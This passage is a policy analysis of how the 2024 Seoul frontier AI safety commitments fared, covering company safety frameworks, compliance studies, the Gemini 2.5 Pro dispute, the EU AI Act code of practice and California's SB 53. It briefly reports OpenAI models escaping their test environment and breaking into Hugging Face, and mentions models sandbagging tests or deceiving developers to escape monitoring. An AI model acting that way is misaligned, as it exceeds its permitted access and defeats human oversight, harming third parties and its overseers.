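| Testing | To assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | What counts as deployment, and how much testing is enough |
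| Outside evaluation | To use external red-teaming and consider outside results "as appropriate" | Who the outsiders are, what access they get and which results count |
| Thresholds | To set levels at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" | Where the levels lie, and which safeguards are adequate |
| Stopping | "In the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
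| Transparency | To report publicly on all of this, with exceptions for safety and commercial secrets | What to withhold, and when to report |

The promise to stop is firmer than the others because it is not qualified by "as appropriate" and makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. According to a note at the end of the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the company makes that assessment itself, and it will never reach its thresholds if it sets them high enough.

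The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they explained their reasons publicly, so revising a framework does not in itself break a promise. It is less clear whether a company can use this clause to drop the promise to stop. The clause covers how companies meet the commitments, and a company that no longer intends to stop has arguably abandoned one of them.

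### Who published a framework

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by the evaluation group METR. The Seoul commitments cannot be the reason these companies wrote frameworks, so the other 13 are a better test of the commitments' effect. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows their status in December 2025.

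| Outcome | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

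Seven of the 13 companies had published a framework, several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, in the week before the deadline. That timing is good evidence that the Seoul promise influenced at least the date of publication. Some might have written a framework anyway, since their largest competitors already had one.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original signatories more harshly just after the deadline. It found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published documents, so the group was judging content as well as publication. xAI had released only a draft, which applied to future models, and did not publish a final version until August. The grades are one advocacy group's opinion, but anyone can check whether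 a company has published a document.

Nothing happened to the companies that missed the deadline, because the commitments contain no penalty. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, more than two years after they signed.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each of the 12 frameworks published by that December. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to testing in a way that draws out a model's full abilities.

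The Seoul text called for thresholds, a promise to halt development and a promise to halt deployment. Six of the 12 frameworks have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's has none. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which most of the other signatories did not take "severe risks" to mean. METR's count records only whether each element is present, not how strict it is.

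Companies that set thresholds set them at different levels. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for malicious use is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no figure.

The thresholds for biological weapons also differ. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level covers help for people with some scientific training to make a known weapon, or for experts to make a new one. G42 asks whether a model could enable someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a weapon. A model that mainly helps experts could therefore reach Microsoft's "High" level but not OpenAI's.

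OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline makes its threshold stricter than it might look. If the company compared each new model with the chatbots already on the market, every model could count as only a small increase in risk. With a fixed baseline, the company has to count all the increases since 2021 together.

Outsiders also have little use for a threshold if they cannot tell how the company measures it. Meta's framework explains part of its method for cyberattacks. Testers give a model a set of simple hacking challenges, and a model that scores below a stated level counts as moderate risk or lower. A model that reaches that level goes on to harder challenges. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta promises automated tests, red-teaming and studies with people but does not disclose what score would cross the threshold.

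The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad assessment of quality. The institute collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, weighting 37 indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
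|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Signing made little visible difference among the companies without a framework. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, yet they received the same grade.

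The reviewers found that few thresholds were quantitative and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's does not name anyone with the authority to decide. The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

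Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The frameworks are public, so their gaps are easier to verify than the grades.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, because business customers decide how to deploy those models and can add their own safety controls. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, since the Seoul text makes no exception for open models and Meta published a framework while releasing model weights.

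### Do companies follow their frameworks?

Much less is known about whether companies have followed their frameworks, because most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic and Meta report that they have fully implemented most of the measures in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, but it cannot verify what companies say about themselves.

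The most systematic study of whether companies keep their promises covers the 2023 White House commitments. It is relevant to Seoul because the Seoul text repeats the substance of all eight White House promises, including internal and external red-teaming, and nine of the first 16 Seoul signatories had also signed the White House commitments.

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the White House commitments. They searched for documents that the signatories had published by the end of 2024, and two researchers scored each company separately. The two agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

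OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. The average was 53. Apple scored lowest with 13, but it had signed a year after the first group and so had the least time to comply. The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. The next weakest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 percent. Labelling AI-generated images and sound had the highest average, 92 percent, but half the companies made no models that generate them and so had little to do.

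Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every type of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US institute. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The companies that build the most capable models therefore disclosed the most. But the study can't show that the promises caused any of this, because it has no scores from before 2023.

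More recent evidence on testing is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with documenting their test procedures and using outside testers. But they also found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, which compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without, on the flagship model under review. Several companies define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people, so these trials would be the most direct way to tell whether a model has crossed one. Companies mostly rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's answers to difficult biology questions, though Anthropic did run uplift trials on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

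OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use". Companies promised in Seoul to assess risks before deployment, but the text leaves unclear whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment, and so whether OpenAI's timing was compatible with the promise. Internal use can also be risky, since staff may give a model access to valuable code and computers.

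There are some signs that thresholds affect decisions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, and the company said that Astra needed stronger ones. Its willingness to announce that a model had crossed its highest threshold suggests that it takes its thresholds seriously. However, OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

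Anthropic gave up sales by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which was a costlier kind of restraint. It still released the model, so this didn't test whether a developer would abandon one altogether.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called the release experimental. Within days, anyone could use it for free. Google had not published a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A Google executive told reporters that the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation once the model was generally available. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a more detailed one at the end of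 April.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. They accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments and setting a dangerous precedent. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model and say when the tests took place.

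Google told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some by the British AI Security Institute and other outside testers. In that answer, Google did not say when the outside tests took place, which was one of the things the parliamentarians wanted to know.

On a strict reading of the commitments, Google has the better case. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. They also promised to be transparent about their assessments and to report publicly on what their models can do, but the text sets no deadline for either. It does not entitle the British institute to test the model before deployment. It mentions evaluations by a company's home government, which for Google is the US government, and by other bodies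 that government considers appropriate.

The parliamentarians have a stronger argument about the purpose of the promise. A safety report helps outsiders most when they are deciding whether to use a model or object to its release, and much less once millions of people are using it. If "experimental" models do not count as deployed, a company can also postpone its obligations by calling a model experimental. Most people would call a model deployed if anyone could use it on a website.

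The dispute was never resolved because nobody had the power to rule on it. Google interpreted its own promise, and its critics could only publish a letter. All three of the parliamentarians' requests would have made the commitment more precise. One sentence in the original text defining "deployment" and requiring a report on the day of deployment would have settled most of the dispute.

### How companies revised their frameworks

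Companies have expanded their frameworks since Seoul, but several have also loosened their promise to stop. The table lists the latest versions that the Future of Life Institute assessed, as of 3 June 2026.

| Company | Latest version | Added or tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months; outside reviews of those reports | A promise to pause alone became a promise to consider it, depending on competitors |
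| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Explicit criteria for choosing which risks to track | Requirements may change in response to competitors; persuasion is no longer a tracked risk |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models | Earlier pause commitments in effect dropped |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Loss of control; a promise to publish how its models should behave | Weaker pause commitments |

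These are four of the six companies whose frameworks contained thresholds and both promises to halt in METR's comparison. The institute did not assess the other two, Microsoft and G42.

The main reason companies have given for changing or qualifying their commitments is competition. Anthropic cited it when it replaced its original policy in February 2026. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what other companies did.

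This reasoning is most convincing when a rival already offers the same dangerous capability. If criminals can get help with cyberattacks from one chatbot, keeping a second one off the market protects few people. It is less convincing for a model that its developer might lose control of, because each such model adds a danger of its own. It also gives little support to a developer that is ahead of everyone else, because that developer has no rival's release to cite.

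The reviewers objected that these conditions encourage a race to the bottom, because each company can wait for the others to stop. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if leading developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had done so. Their proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

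The promise in the Seoul text does not depend on what competitors do, so the changes are hard to reconcile with it. Companies can point to the clause that lets their approaches evolve, and they have largely met its requirement to explain themselves. They could also argue that a threshold for risk, unlike one for capability, should account for what is already on the market. The text allows this because companies may define thresholds by "estimates of risk" or by the context in which they deploy a model.

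On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was again rewriting its Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the critical cyber threshold, and that new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. In late September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. The proposed rule would go further than the Seoul text, which calls for risk assessment during training only "as appropriate".

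Anthropic's second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, uses a threshold that comes from a statute. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, close to the figures in California's law. The company's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for far more extreme events, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic can revise that voluntary definition at any time, without the legislation needed to change the statutory one.

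## How did European law turn these promises into duties?

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of frontier models to test them since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not. The Act sets out this duty in a few lines. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, supplies the detail.

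### What the Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. That test becomes harder to meet as models improve, but the 10^25 figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

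Under Article 55, developers of these models must:

- evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using them
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- keep the models and the equipment they run on adequately secure.

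Article 55 ranks high on obligation but fairly low on precision. It doesn't specify how much risk is too much, and it doesn't require outside testers or official approval before release. It also relies on standardised protocols that hardly exist, since the national AI institutes are still working out how to get comparable results from the same test.

The law delegates extensive enforcement powers to the Commission, which can demand documents, access and test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

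### What is in force now

The duties on new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that it postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit content about people without their consent. Enforcement of the frontier-model duties began on the original date. The policy writer Anton Leicht's criticism that the Act has been repeatedly delayed, which Schwab and colleagues summarise,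 applies to the high-risk rules but not to these duties.

Technical standards are one reason for the difference. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act works like a product-safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are operational rules written by European standards bodies such as CEN. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards for high-risk systems were late, which helped make the case for postponing the Act's rules on those systems. For frontier models, the Act provided for a code of practice that could be ready sooner. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a possible "bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard".

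### How the code works, step by step

Independent experts selected by the AI Office wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out a procedure that starts before a model's release and continues after it.

A signatory training a model that will pass the computing threshold must notify the Commission. It then has at most four weeks to approve a safety framework, which must in any case be ready two weeks before release. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and when it expects to reach the next one. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

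The company then identifies the risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, and it writes scenarios for each one. A scenario might describe a person with basic laboratory training using the model to make a known pathogen.

The scenarios determine how rigorously the company must test the model. Its testers have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so if those people could retrain it to stop refusing requests, the testers should do the same. They also have to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need enough time and access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The code describes 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

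Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process. A company is also exempt if it looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call, but could not appoint any who were qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty. This promise is much firmer than Seoul's "as appropriate", though the second exception could matter a lot if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

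Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to submit the full report if the company supplies an interim one. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

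After release, the company updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It has two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

This procedure would have settled part of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Act, supplying a model free of charge in the course of business counts as putting it on the market, so the label "experimental" would probably not have postponed the report. But the report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code provides for lighter tests during training and internal use, at points the company chooses, so a company could use a model widely among its own staff before outsiders finish testing it.

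### Who signed, and what a signature changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer is on the list. Nine of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments have signed the safety chapter.

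Meta still has all the duties in Article 55. Signing the code changes how a company shows that it meets them. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The code remains soft law. A signatory does not break the law merely by departing from it, and the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest defence.

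By signing the code, Mistral committed to giving the AI Office a safety framework if it has a model with systemic risk. The public might never see that framework, so outsiders cannot judge from the lack of a published one whether Mistral is following the code.

### From "intolerable" to "acceptable" risk

The code contains a considerably changed version of the Seoul promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop if a model's risks could not be kept below them. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains an intermediate version.

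| Question | Seoul commitments | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the line? | Risk that is "intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated" | A tier of "unacceptable" risk, "potentially in the absence of" safeguards | Risk must be "acceptable", with a safety margin |
| What defines it? | Capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, context or other factors | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, type of use, or a mixture | For the four compulsory risks, measurable tiers based on capabilities; other measures are optional extras |
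| Do companies share a scale? | No | Where possible, a "fixed and comparable scale" | No |
| Must they look ahead? | Monitor how close a model is to a threshold | Estimate when they will reach each remaining tier | Estimate when they will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Must they give reasons? | Explain how they chose the thresholds | Justify the tiers | Justify the tiers and show that they keep risk acceptable |

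The threshold became more exact. The tiers that define it must refer to what the model can do, not only to how the company plans to deploy it. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so a company always has a next threshold to watch for. The promise to stop no longer applies only "in the extreme", and it now extends to models already on the market.

The code leaves open what counts as "acceptable" and how large the safety margin must be, requiring only that the margin be "appropriate". It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition is still loose, but it gives the AI Office a standard to apply.

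The second draft would have measured the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 percent. The third draft dropped all such performance indicators, and the final text also lacks the shared scale. The compulsory list of risks no longer includes large-scale illegal discrimination. Hundreds of people took part in the drafting, so it is hard to know who wanted these changes. The loss of the shared scale probably matters most, because outsiders could have used it to see whether one company tolerated more risk than another.

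### Did the Seoul commitments cause this?

The Seoul commitments cannot explain the duty itself, because negotiators had settled the AI Act's content months before the commitments were announced on 21 May 2024, the same day EU governments gave the Act their final approval. The commitments more plausibly influenced the code of practice, since Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* (2024) reported that alignment with those approaches was one of six drafting principles from the beginning.

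As examples of what they meant, the drafters mentioned standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standards bodies. In the second draft, they judged which risks were widely recognised using the G7's Hiroshima code, reports from the UN and the OECD, and the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chaired both that scientific report and one of the working groups for the EU code. The Seoul company commitments are not on the list of sources. This is weak evidence against their influence, since the list was for choosing risks and not for setting thresholds, but the final chapter doesn't name them anywhere either.

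The wording, however, suggests that the drafters knew the Seoul text and probably used it. Like the Seoul text, the second draft defines the threshold by the risk that would exist without safeguards, asks companies to explain how they chose it, and lets them choose what to measure. The final code also asks companies to describe how input from governments affects their decisions, and the Seoul text had called for home governments' input on thresholds. Any one of these similarities could be a coincidence, but it is less likely that all of them are.

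Some company frameworks with thresholds are older than the Seoul text, and under the second draft of the code, signatories were to take other companies' published frameworks into account. The code would therefore probably have contained thresholds even without the Seoul commitments. Seoul may still have influenced the code indirectly, because its deadline led companies to publish several new frameworks a month before the third draft.

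The final code names one result of the governments' statement from Seoul, the network of AI safety institutes, as a possible source of information about risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has begun cautiously. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

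The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia got a request. The Commission did not name them. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

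The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If he is right, the code's five-day reporting rule did not work as its drafters intended. The code covers a model's whole life cycle, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report on models it was testing.

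On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. By early December the Commission did not appear to have recalled a model or fined a developer under these powers.

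Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The unit has to examine reports from some of the world's richest companies, each with several models and frequent updates. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help it decide where to look. Leicht also argues that enforcement against American developers is politically fragile, and recalling a leading American model would severely test that.

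Writers disagree about how far the EU rules affect testing elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that companies can give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because only the paperwork has to differ. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so it costs too much to do them only for Europe. The second argument is more convincing for testing, since a company that has tested a model for its European release has tested it for everyone. But a company could release a model elsewhere first and test it for Europe later.

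### Who decides what is acceptable?

The main objection to the code is that companies still set their own thresholds. A company could define its tiers so generously that almost any model is acceptable, and still follow the procedure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers decide how much risk to accept, but replies that they must fix their criteria in advance, so they cannot simply adjust them when they want to release a model.

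That reply is only partly right, because companies may update their frameworks. A company that expects its next model to cross a tier could raise the tier first. It would have to record the change, explain it and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. These requirements make the change more awkward but don't prevent it.

A regulator can now question the thresholds. Unlike Google's critics in the Gemini dispute, the AI Office can make a company produce its test results and can find that it has failed to assess or reduce risk as Article 55 requires. The company could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, whose rulings would gradually define "acceptable" more precisely, much as courts have done with "due care".

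The AI Office would have the best chance against a company whose thresholds were clearly looser than everyone else's. It would have more trouble if all the leading developers loosened theirs together, as several did with their voluntary pledges in 2026. The code defines "best practice" by what developers accept, so a common retreat could lower that standard. But the code often calls for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. That standard also depends on research, so companies do not control it entirely. The rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks also makes no exception for a company whose competitors have already released a similar one.

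## How did the United States and South Korea turn these promises into law?

Legislators in South Korea and three American states have passed safety legislation for frontier developers, but the US Congress has passed none. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 2027. South Korea requires risk management for very large models, although when the law took effect, its science ministry knew of no model that met the criteria. The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments, which companies made at the White House in 2023 and again in 2026.

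### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The version the legislature passed in August covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, make sure they could shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Wiener's first draft already had a similar ban, so he cannot have taken it from the companies' promise in Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous.

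OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had made that promise in May, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but has no ban on release, no compulsory audit and no shutdown requirement. The first bill's focus on size was therefore probably not his main objection.

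SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes how it:

- incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices
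- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
- adds safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- responds to safety incidents
- manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight.

The developer must also explain its internal governance and how it updates the framework. The law doesn't set a minimum for any of these, so a developer that describes fairly limited outside testing has probably complied, as long as it carries out that testing.

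The duty to follow the framework turns a company's promises into law. If a framework commits the developer to bring in outside biologists before each release and the developer skips them once, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the state can enforce only the document that the company publishes under the statute, so Anthropic's separate compliance framework matters more in court than its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put cautious ones in the statutory document. It can also loosen the statutory document if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

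California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part, before or when it releases a new model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Had the law applied in March 2025, Google could have argued that this exception covered the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that would have been hard to defend once anyone could use the model for free.

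Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape controls or monitoring, even if it causes no harm. This applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

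For a company just above the revenue limit, SB 53's maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue per violation, compared with 3 percent of turnover under the EU's AI Act. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, but private plaintiffs have started to cite the law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The plaintiffs are suing under a California computer-fraud statute and cite SB 53 to argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

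### Did Seoul influence SB 53?

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated | Levels for judging whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" |
| Definition of the harm | Left to each company | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds |
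| International rules | Thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements" that bind the home government | The framework must describe how the company incorporates "international standards", among others |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No such duty |

SB 53 does not name the Seoul commitments. The two texts share an idea and the word "thresholds", but no phrase long enough to show copying. Their international references also differ. In Seoul, companies accepted that agreements between governments should guide where they set their thresholds. SB 53 requires companies only to describe how they use international standards, which could come from an engineering body, and lists these beside national and industry standards.

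The legislative record points to domestic sources for SB 53. When Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, it only declared an intent to legislate on frontier AI. Amendments in late February added provisions on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Newsom had convened an expert group after the veto, and its final report recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiener added the framework and reporting duties in July, a few weeks after the report was published. In the bill's findings, the legislature states that major developers have already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently.

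The Seoul summit probably helped make that finding true, because seven of the signatories published their first frameworks after it. This influence is indirect at best, and California was already considering mandatory safety protocols in SB 1047 before the summit.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did leave distinctive wording in California law. It covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 1047 used the same phrase, and so does SB 53. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California still enforces the definition through SB 53.

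### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. As passed, the bill banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, which they did in early 2026.

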